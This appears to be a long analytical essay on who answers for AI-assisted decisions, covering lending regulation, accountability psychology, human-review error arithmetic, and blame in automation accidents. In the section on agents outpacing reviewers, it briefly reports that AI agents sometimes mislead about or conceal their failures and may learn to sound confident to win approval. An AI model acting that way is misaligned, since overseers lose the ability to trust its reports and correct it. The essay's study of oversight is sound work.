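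Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework is too weak. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), its director of economic growth and financial stability, Phillip Basil, complains that the OCC has left out the basic principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. Morrison Foerster's summary does say that the board "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, but Basil has a point, because the board can also choose not to. The American Banker article asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human". A bank that couldn't would not be in breach of the OCC's framework.

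### The refused applicant's right to reasons

A different body of law covers loan applicants in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 to forbid discrimination in lending, also requires lenders to give reasons for "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

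The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The bank can't just tell the courier that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. She would have a right to these reasons even though the loan is for a work van, because Regulation B gives businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million nearly the same protection as consumers.

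The bank's letter might say "temporary or irregular employment", one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form. That would be acceptable if gaps in her income lowered her score. If the model had instead lowered it because of the district where she delivers parcels, the bank could not tick the employment box just because it was the closest one on the list.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 rejected the excuse that a lender's technology was too complicated for the lender to identify its reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to rely on the sample form when its reasons don't match the real ones. For example, a lender that refused someone because of her profession probably wouldn't comply by telling her that her income was insufficient. The bureau can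 withdraw circulars far more easily than it can amend a regulation, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. But these two circulars only interpreted existing law, so lenders must give specific reasons whether or not the circulars remain in effect.

Regulation B applies whether a person or a model made the decision. The reasons the bank gives must relate to the factors a loan officer actually reviewed, if she used her own judgement, or to the factors actually scored, if the bank used a scoring system. American law therefore covers decisions in which a human was meaningfully involved, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not, but it provides no right to have a human reconsider the case.

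The bank must give the courier an explanation, but it need not justify its decision. It has to disclose a factor that counted against her even if the factor's connection with repayment is unclear, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. It need not show that the factor is a good one or say how it affected the result. She can sue over a defective notice or discrimination, and a court can award her actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But the Act gives her no forum to argue that true and lawful reasons are foolish.

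Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, as well as independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already largely guarantees the explanation. The audits would address the harder problem of finding out whether the stated reasons are the real ones, which an applicant who reads "irregular employment" can't check. Morrison Foerster notes that AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties but can make an outcome harder to explain. A bank therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't explain the refusals, however well the model predicts defaults.

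### Naming the person in charge

British law puts more weight on individuals. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The response was the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016. Each senior manager must have a regulator's approval and a written statement of her responsibilities. The regulators can fine or ban her if the bank breaks a rule in her area and they show that she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

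The regime's first big technology case, which did not involve AI, began in April 2018, when TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. The authority held him responsible for how he had supervised the work, and it did not need to show that he had written the faulty software or made the decision that locked out any particular customer.

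The same approach would apply to the 60 defaults. Suppose the bank's chief risk officer saw the figures in March and had still done nothing in December, by which time the bank had broken its lending rules. The regulators would ask what she knew, whom she consulted and why she waited. She could defend herself with minutes, test results and evidence that she had pressed the developers for an answer, and she would not need to know anything about the individual borrowers. (Whether such a manager has enough control over an AI system to deserve the blame is a further question.)

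The Prudential Regulation Authority already applies this regime to model risk. Under its principles, in effect since May 2024, banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements should make a senior manager responsible for their whole model risk management framework. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2024 that a senior manager's responsibilities include the use of AI in her part of the business. On that view, a bank doesn't need a separate AI executive, because the head of lending is already responsible for lending done by software.

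In 2026 the debate turned to what the head of lending must do to meet that responsibility. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' preference for relying on their existing rules as a wait-and-see approach. It recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on who is accountable for harm caused through AI and how much assurance senior managers should obtain. This request is sensible because "reasonable steps" works as a standard when people roughly agree on what a careful manager does, and few can yet say how much testing is enough for an agent that changes with every supplier update.

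Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and it explicitly covers AI and machine learning. Institutions must rate each model's risk, using factors including its autonomy, its effect on customers and the size of the portfolio, and match their checks to the rating. They must also assign roles such as owner, developer, reviewer and approver, but a role can belong to a unit instead of one person. Canada will therefore have stricter rules than the United States for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, but weaker rules than the United Kingdom on managers' personal accountability for failures.

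### Which reading finance applies

None of these regimes adopts the strong reading of the accountability criterion. They differ in who has to answer, and to whom.

| Rules | Who answers | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (United States) | The bank, through people with defined roles | Bank examiners | How it builds, tests and uses its models |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (United States) | The lender | The applicant, regulators and courts | The principal reasons for a refusal |
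| Senior Managers Regime (United Kingdom) | A named senior manager, as well as the bank | The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority | Reasonable management of her area |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | The institution, with a role for each task | The federal supervisor | The model's risk from design to retirement |

Finance applies the weak reading towards the applicant. The lender must give the courier its reasons, but no particular person has to vouch for them. Finance applies the middle reading towards the regulator, fully in the United Kingdom and loosely in North America, where the people responsible for a model need not face any personal penalty. Even the United Kingdom applies the less demanding version of the middle reading, in which the named human must be able to defend the system and how she managed it, but not each result.

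A defender of the strong reading could object that bank supervision is a poor test because supervisors mostly want to keep banks solvent. A portfolio of 1,000 loans matters more for solvency than any one applicant, which would explain why supervisors examine models and leave individual decisions alone. The objection holds for SR 26-2, whose checks can't even detect that the bank wrongly refused the courier, but not for Regulation B, under which the outside party is the applicant herself and the account concerns her own case. That is exactly the situation the criterion describes, and lawmakers required true reasons without requiring a human to make the decision.

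The objection does expose Bovens's problem of many eyes. An American bank can satisfy its examiner about the model while the courier gets a letter listing up to four reasons, which nobody has to discuss with her, even if her quiet winter months skewed the model's result.

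## Whether human reviewers who must answer for decisions improve them

Psychologists can test whether people take more care over a decision when they expect to answer for it. They tell some people, but not others, that they will have to explain their judgements, and then compare the two groups.

### When having to answer improves judgement

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review of these experiments by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that accountability helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a judgement than in the result. "Most forms of accountability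 do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice," Tetlock said in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck 2017).

People who must justify a decision tend to look for the defensible position that takes the least effort. If a loan officer knows that the people she answers to like low default rates, she can refuse every doubtful applicant without thinking hard about any of them. If she doesn't know what they want, she has to imagine several objections and prepare for each, which means looking at the case. If she is asked for reasons after she has refused the loan and can't take it back, she will mostly collect arguments for the refusal, and she may end up more certain of it than before. Tetlock calls this "post-decisional bolstering".

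Outside forums meet these conditions only in part. The officer knows from the start that somebody may ask her to justify her decision, and she can't know whether it will be the courier, an ombudsman or a court. But regulators publish their standards, and the bank's lawyers have probably told her which answers satisfy regulators. Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that people at work usually know who their audience is. The findings on timing suggest that when the courier asks for a review, the bank should assign it to someone other than the officer who refused her.

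What the officer has to answer for also matters. She may be judged on her process, such as whether she checked the payslips and asked about the gaps, or on her outcomes, such as how many of her borrowers defaulted. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that process accountability usually did better in the laboratory, producing more thorough searches and better-calibrated probabilities. Outcome accountability had some successes on tasks that call for holistic judgement, but people who had to answer for their accuracy were also less willing to use a rule the experimenters had given them. A loan officer whose bonus shrinks with every default might likewise second-guess a model that predicts defaults better than she does.

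Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage process accountability showed in the laboratory carries over to real organisations. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know which procedure their evaluator considered good, so they had to work one out. A bank writes its procedure down, so an officer can follow the checklist and defend herself without ever noticing that it has no line for seasonal work. More recent results don't settle the matter. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025), neither kind of accountability stopped people's own interests from influencing their judgements of someone's character.

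### Accountability and automation bias

That research mostly concerned people judging other people, with no machine involved. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which people worked with one. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that these instruments were always right, but they still followed the aid 3.92 times out of six. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

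Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by telling some participants in the flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Cummings recounts in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that accountable participants missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. The improvement appeared among those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the best direct evidence for the psychological assumption behind the accountability criterion, that people make better decisions when they must answer for them.

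Skitka and her colleagues traced the missed events to lapses of attention. People followed wrong instructions partly because they didn't check, but also because they believed the aid knew better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In weak automation bias, people don't consult readily available contrary evidence, like a loan officer who never opens the courier's bank statements. In strong automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, like an officer who sees the winter pattern and assumes the model already accounts for it. Expecting to be questioned should make the first officer open the statements. It may do nothing for the second, who trusts the model too much, and it could make her decisions worse if her bank accepts "I followed the model" as an answer.

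Later, smaller experiments have mostly had similar results. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among the students who had to answer for their performance. Wilkins told half of 40 participants to expect an interview after a computer game and told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with an automated partner, but the second group may have had no reason to try.

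When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so perhaps having to answer to an experimenter made little difference to them. It is unclear whether bank staff would respond more like the pilots or the students.

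In all these tasks, people could also detect the machine's errors quickly and reliably by looking at a gauge. The loan officer has no such way to check whether the courier will repay.

### What reviewers do with AI advice

More recent studies have looked at people who check AI output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Paying people for good performance did not improve it, possibly because they were already trying hard.

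The finding about effort is a problem for any scheme that holds reviewers to account by making them justify their disagreements. Suppose the loan officer can confirm a refusal with one click but must write half a page to overturn it. The bank gets a good record of why she overturned each refusal, but the extra work gives her a reason to overturn fewer.

Some studies may have found automation bias because their participants had no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing this bias had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on unfamiliar tasks such as predicting reoffending. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Professional accountability may partly explain the difference, but experts also know more, and the survey can't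 separate the two effects.

In an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Some received recommendations from a system built to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

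The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind the study, reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, so they were not simply deferring to it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because someone who goes by her own opinion will treat good and bad advice alike. The EU Policy Lab (2025) added that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the professionals' own prejudices. Discrimination is also hard for a reviewer to see because she handles one file at a time, and each refusal may look reasonable even if the system refuses far too many women. The experiment varied the AI and not the reviewers' accountability, so it can't show whether expecting hard questions about their decisions would have helped.

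Giving reviewers more information may not improve their decisions either. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with AI advice, both with and without explanations of how fair that advice was. They agreed with the AI in 58.85 per cent of cases without the explanations and 56.61 per cent with them. The data are compatible with anything from a two-point rise in agreement to a fall of more than six points. Even a clear fall would not show that participants had reviewed the advice better, because the measure counts disagreement with the AI whether the AI was right or wrong.

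### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can err by letting a wrong output through or by overturning a correct one. Because most outputs of a decent system are correct, she has many more chances to make the second mistake.

Suppose a credit model decides 10,000 applications and gets 500, or 5 per cent, wrong. A reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors, so she fixes 200 and leaves 300. She also wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates 285 new errors. There are now 585 errors, and the error rate has risen from 5 to 5.85 per cent. To keep it at 5 per cent, she would have to catch 285 of the original 500 errors, or 57 per cent.

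In general, if the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's catch rate is *c* and her rate of wrongly overturning correct outputs is *f*, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the probability that the reviewer overturns a wrong decision, and *f* is the probability that the reviewer overturns a correct one. With a 5 per cent error rate, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, and the required ratio rises as the error rate falls.

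| System's error rate | Error rate after review (40% caught, 3% wrongly overturned) | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 12% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 27% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 57% |
| 1% | 3.57% | Impossible |

If a reviewer wrongly overturns 3 per cent of correct decisions, they will add more errors than they remove once the system's error rate is below about 2.9 per cent, even if they catch every error the system makes.

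Accountability helps in this calculation only if it makes the reviewer more discerning. If she starts to catch 60 per cent of the errors and still overturns 3 per cent of the correct decisions, the total error rate falls to 4.85 per cent. But a nervous reviewer may overturn more decisions, whether they are right or wrong. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors and overturns 5 per cent of the correct decisions, the total rises to 6.75 per cent, which is higher than it was without accountability.

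The rates in the example are invented, but experiments with real people show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 such experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do well where the people alone had been better than the AI.

A second reviewer might not help much. Cummings warns of "social loafing", the tendency to try less hard when others share a task, and suspects that people can hand responsibility to a computer in the same way. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, a safeguard that depends on each checking as carefully as they would alone.

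### What a reviewer can add besides accuracy

The arithmetic assumes that every error is equally bad, and a defender of human review can reject that assumption. If letting a wrong refusal stand does twice as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the reviewer in the example breaks even at a catch rate of 28.5 per cent. Her rate of 40 per cent is well above that, so her review does more good than harm.

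The reviewer also doesn't have to review every case. Suppose only applicants who think the bank has made a mistake ask for a review, and 30 per cent of their refusals are wrong. The same mediocre reviewer would reduce the error rate in this group from 30 to 20.1 per cent. This is a good argument for a right to review on request, as in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, but a much weaker one for requiring a human to decide every case.

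The system's data also leaves out some facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career showing that simple formulas often beat expert judgement, gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The courier's new contract with a supermarket might be a similar exception. But Meehl warned that experts see such exceptions too often, and that is how the 285 new errors come about.

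A hearing may also have value even if it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students give their opinion of a work target only after the experimenter had already set it. These students still rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say at all did, though less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. So the courier may reasonably want to tell her story to a person. But the result should make her wary, since it means a bank can make applicants feel better treated by hearing them out, even if nothing they say can affect the decision.

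### A signature without a review

All of this assumes that the reviewer looks at the case. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna denied some claims. A system called PXDX flagged tests and procedures that Cigna didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor signed the denials, often in batches and without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

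Cigna objected that the system only matched codes and was not AI, that it covered common and inexpensive procedures, and that nobody went without care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still face the bill, and some sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, partly because their health plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

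This arrangement formally met even the strong reading of the accountability criterion, since a licensed doctor signed every denial, but it would almost certainly count as solely automated under the test of meaningful human involvement in European data protection law. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim catches almost no errors and wrongly overturns almost no correct outputs, so the error rate is about the same as the software's alone.

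The doctors also had little reason to expect questions. According to an estimate in one company document, only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal against such a denial. If hardly anyone asks for an explanation, the prospect of having to give one can't do much to improve a decision, whoever makes it.

### Green's proposal

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies ask of human overseers with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He thinks the policies themselves do harm, because the promise of oversight reassures people and so lets agencies adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too flawed to use. It also lets agencies shift responsibility for the algorithms' failures to the overseers.

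Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for this kind of decision at all, and to show with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead. For the courier's bank, the evidence could come from a trial in which officers review a few thousand old applications whose correct outcomes the bank already knows. If they catch 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the correct decisions, the bank can't cite their review as a safeguard against error.

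Green wrote about governments, and democratic approval doesn't suit a private lender well, although a financial regulator could take over part of the role. The proposal could also be biased towards the old way of doing things. Nobody asked the bank to prove that its loan officers made good decisions before it bought the model, and they may have made more mistakes than the model and its reviewers make together. A fair version of the proposal would test the loan officers in the same way as the model and its reviewers.

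Under Green's proposal, humans still make an important decision, whether to use the system, and the institution must answer for it. Bank regulators already expect something close to this for credit models, but Green would also test the reviewers.

### When agents work faster than people can read

A credit score gives a loan officer one number to check. An AI agent that handles the whole application produces a plan, searches, messages to other agents, and a written conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people can't meaningfully review this material as fast as it appears. If the agent processes 40 applications a day and takes 150 steps on each, one officer working eight hours has 4.8 seconds to review each step. Cummings describes similar time pressure during the Iraq war, when operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds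 to veto the computer's solution, and the system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

In practice the officer will read the agent's summary. Experienced programmers do much the same, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their work or conceal failures, so an officer who checks only the summary is trusting the agent to report its own mistakes. Asking her for permission more often doesn't help, because it leads to the unthinking approvals that Tomašev and colleagues warned about.

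Reviewing may also make people worse at it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators with only the rare and difficult cases while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them. After two years of approving summaries, the courier's loan officer might no longer be able to read a set of irregular accounts. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe a possible feedback loop, in which tired users approve whatever sounds confident and agents trained on those approvals learn to sound confident.

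Some of the evidence in this position paper is thin, such as programmers' reports about their own attention and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks the person to authorise the action. The difference in workload is real, but better tools might still be able to reduce it.

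Mitchell and colleagues propose fairly practical remedies. A bank could plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether officers catch them, and watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It could also have officers process some applications without the agent to keep up their skills, and avoid setting file-closure targets for anyone who reviews refusals. Planted errors would be especially useful to an outside forum such as a regulator, which could ask what share of them the officers caught last month. That share is much more informative than a signature on each file. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on whatever is measured.

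They also suggest that the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's. This protects her from anchoring on the agent's answer and gives her reasons of her own if she has to defend the decision later. It also takes time. If she needs twenty minutes to form a view of each application, she can review only 24 of the day's 40, and the bank must hire another officer, slow the agent down or let the remaining 16 go out without her independent view.

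## How blame falls on a person who had little control

If the bank sends out those 16 applications under the officer's name anyway, she will have to answer for refusals she never examined. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The legal side of this problem is called a "liability sponge".

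Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, traces the problem to the way engineers divide control between a system and its human operator. They let the system run in normal conditions, because it is usually safer than a person, and leave the operator to take over when it fails. Regulators and the public still treat the operator as the one in charge. The operator therefore remains responsible after losing most of the control, and regains it only in an emergency, with little time to understand what is happening.

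### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's earliest case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and backup systems started, as designed. But someone had left valves in the backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and a relief valve jammed open, so cooling water drained away. No control-room instrument directly showed how much was left, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

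The operators made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. The president's commission on the accident partly agreed, writing that the equipment was good enough to have kept it minor "except for human failures". But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running, and the control room's designers had not included the gauge that the operators needed. Elish observes that when people say "human error", they generally mean the operator's error and not the designer's.

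In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer turned off the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

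French investigators cited the sensors, the cockpit's feedback, and the crew's training and response. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned much further down that Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type on other planes.

Elish relies heavily on headlines, and two famous accidents can't show how often operators take the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its screen indicated that no dose had gone out, so technicians gave another. The manufacturer, not the technicians, took the blame. The technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, well-publicised accidents,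 when people look for a cause before anyone has investigated.

### Autopilots in court

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), an earlier study of American aviation law, found that courts had adapted to the autopilot without changing who was responsible. A federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Certification standards require autopilots to be designed so that the pilot has three seconds to correct a malfunction in a climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang know of no study that supports these figures. If the autopilot hands over control within these limits, it has worked correctly, and whatever goes wrong next looks like pilot error.

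The lawsuits show that a pilot can be at fault in many ways. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiffs argued that the crew of an airliner had accidentally switched off the autopilot because the switch had no guard. The autopilot's manufacturer won because its manual had warned about the switch. According to Elish and Hwang, a pilot may also be responsible for an error caused by faulty information from the autopilot.

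Manufacturers did lose when enough evidence survived. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, the plaintiffs could show that the autopilot had malfunctioned as the pilot disengaged it. But crashes destroy most such evidence. The defendant was also often the airline rather than the pilot. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot fault caused a violent manoeuvre that injured a passenger, and an appeal court required the airline to prove that it could not have prevented this. The airline maintained the autopilot and had replaced one of its parts the day before, so the blame was not misplaced. The cases are better evidence that manufacturers escaped liability than that individual pilots bore it.

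### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and she could brake or steer at any moment.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted her path correctly, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. It kept changing its classification of her and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. That was too late because Uber had not designed its braking system to avoid an imminent collision, according to KPBS (2019), which cited the federal findings. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have stopped the car, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. That left Vasquez as the only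 protection. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, gave her distraction as the probable cause in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them from growing complacent. Fortune (2019) reported that the testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and that less than five months before the crash Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking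 more than four seconds before the original impact.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A year later, prosecutors cleared Uber of all criminal liability (MIT Technology Review, *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame*, 2019). They charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). ABC15 reported that her plea agreement allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

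Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have saved Herzberg by watching the road. But she didn't choose the software, disable the Volvo's brakes or remove the second operator, and psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. The NTSB criticized several parties, while prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had the least influence over the test programme. This fits Elish's account, but the civil outcome was different, because Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks.

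### A verdict against the maker

Tesla fared worse than Uber in a crash where the human was, if anything, more clearly at fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

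McGee settled with the victims. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement (Fortune, 2025).

The plaintiffs argued that the car didn't restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also attacked Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video that in effect presented the driver as a liability sponge, telling viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

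In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, so the company may not have to pay the full amount. The chamber, which supports Tesla, points out in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation contends that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

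In its objection, the foundation overlooks that two parties can each deserve blame for different choices. McGee chose to look for his phone, but Tesla could foresee that some drivers would do this, and it chose how the system would respond when they did.

### How people divide the blame

In Tempe and in Key Largo, both the human and the machine failed. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied this kind of case in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a fatal crash in a car with a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one version, only the secondary driver made a mistake, taking over from a primary driver who was on a safe course and hitting a pedestrian. In the other, both made mistakes, because the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary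 driver didn't intervene.

When only the human or the machine made a mistake, participants mostly blamed whichever had made it. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and his colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automated cars, and that lawmakers should set the safety standards themselves.

Other experiments point the other way. Peng Liu and Yong Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that people judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if the human had. How a crash is described evidently affects people's judgments, and people who read a short account don't hear expert witnesses or see a company's internal documents, as the Benavides jury did. That jury still assigned McGee, the driver, twice as much blame as Tesla, but given what he was doing, the split doesn't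 prove that the jurors were biased against humans.

### Liable for following the AI and for overruling it

A doctor's choice to follow or reject an AI's advice can also become evidence against the doctor. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

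Jurors judged doctors more favorably for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care, but doctors who rejected a non-standard recommendation and gave standard care got no similar protection. Tobia and his colleagues found this fairly reassuring because it suggests that the law won't discourage doctors from using AI, though it is less reassuring for a doctor who has good reason to disagree with the AI.

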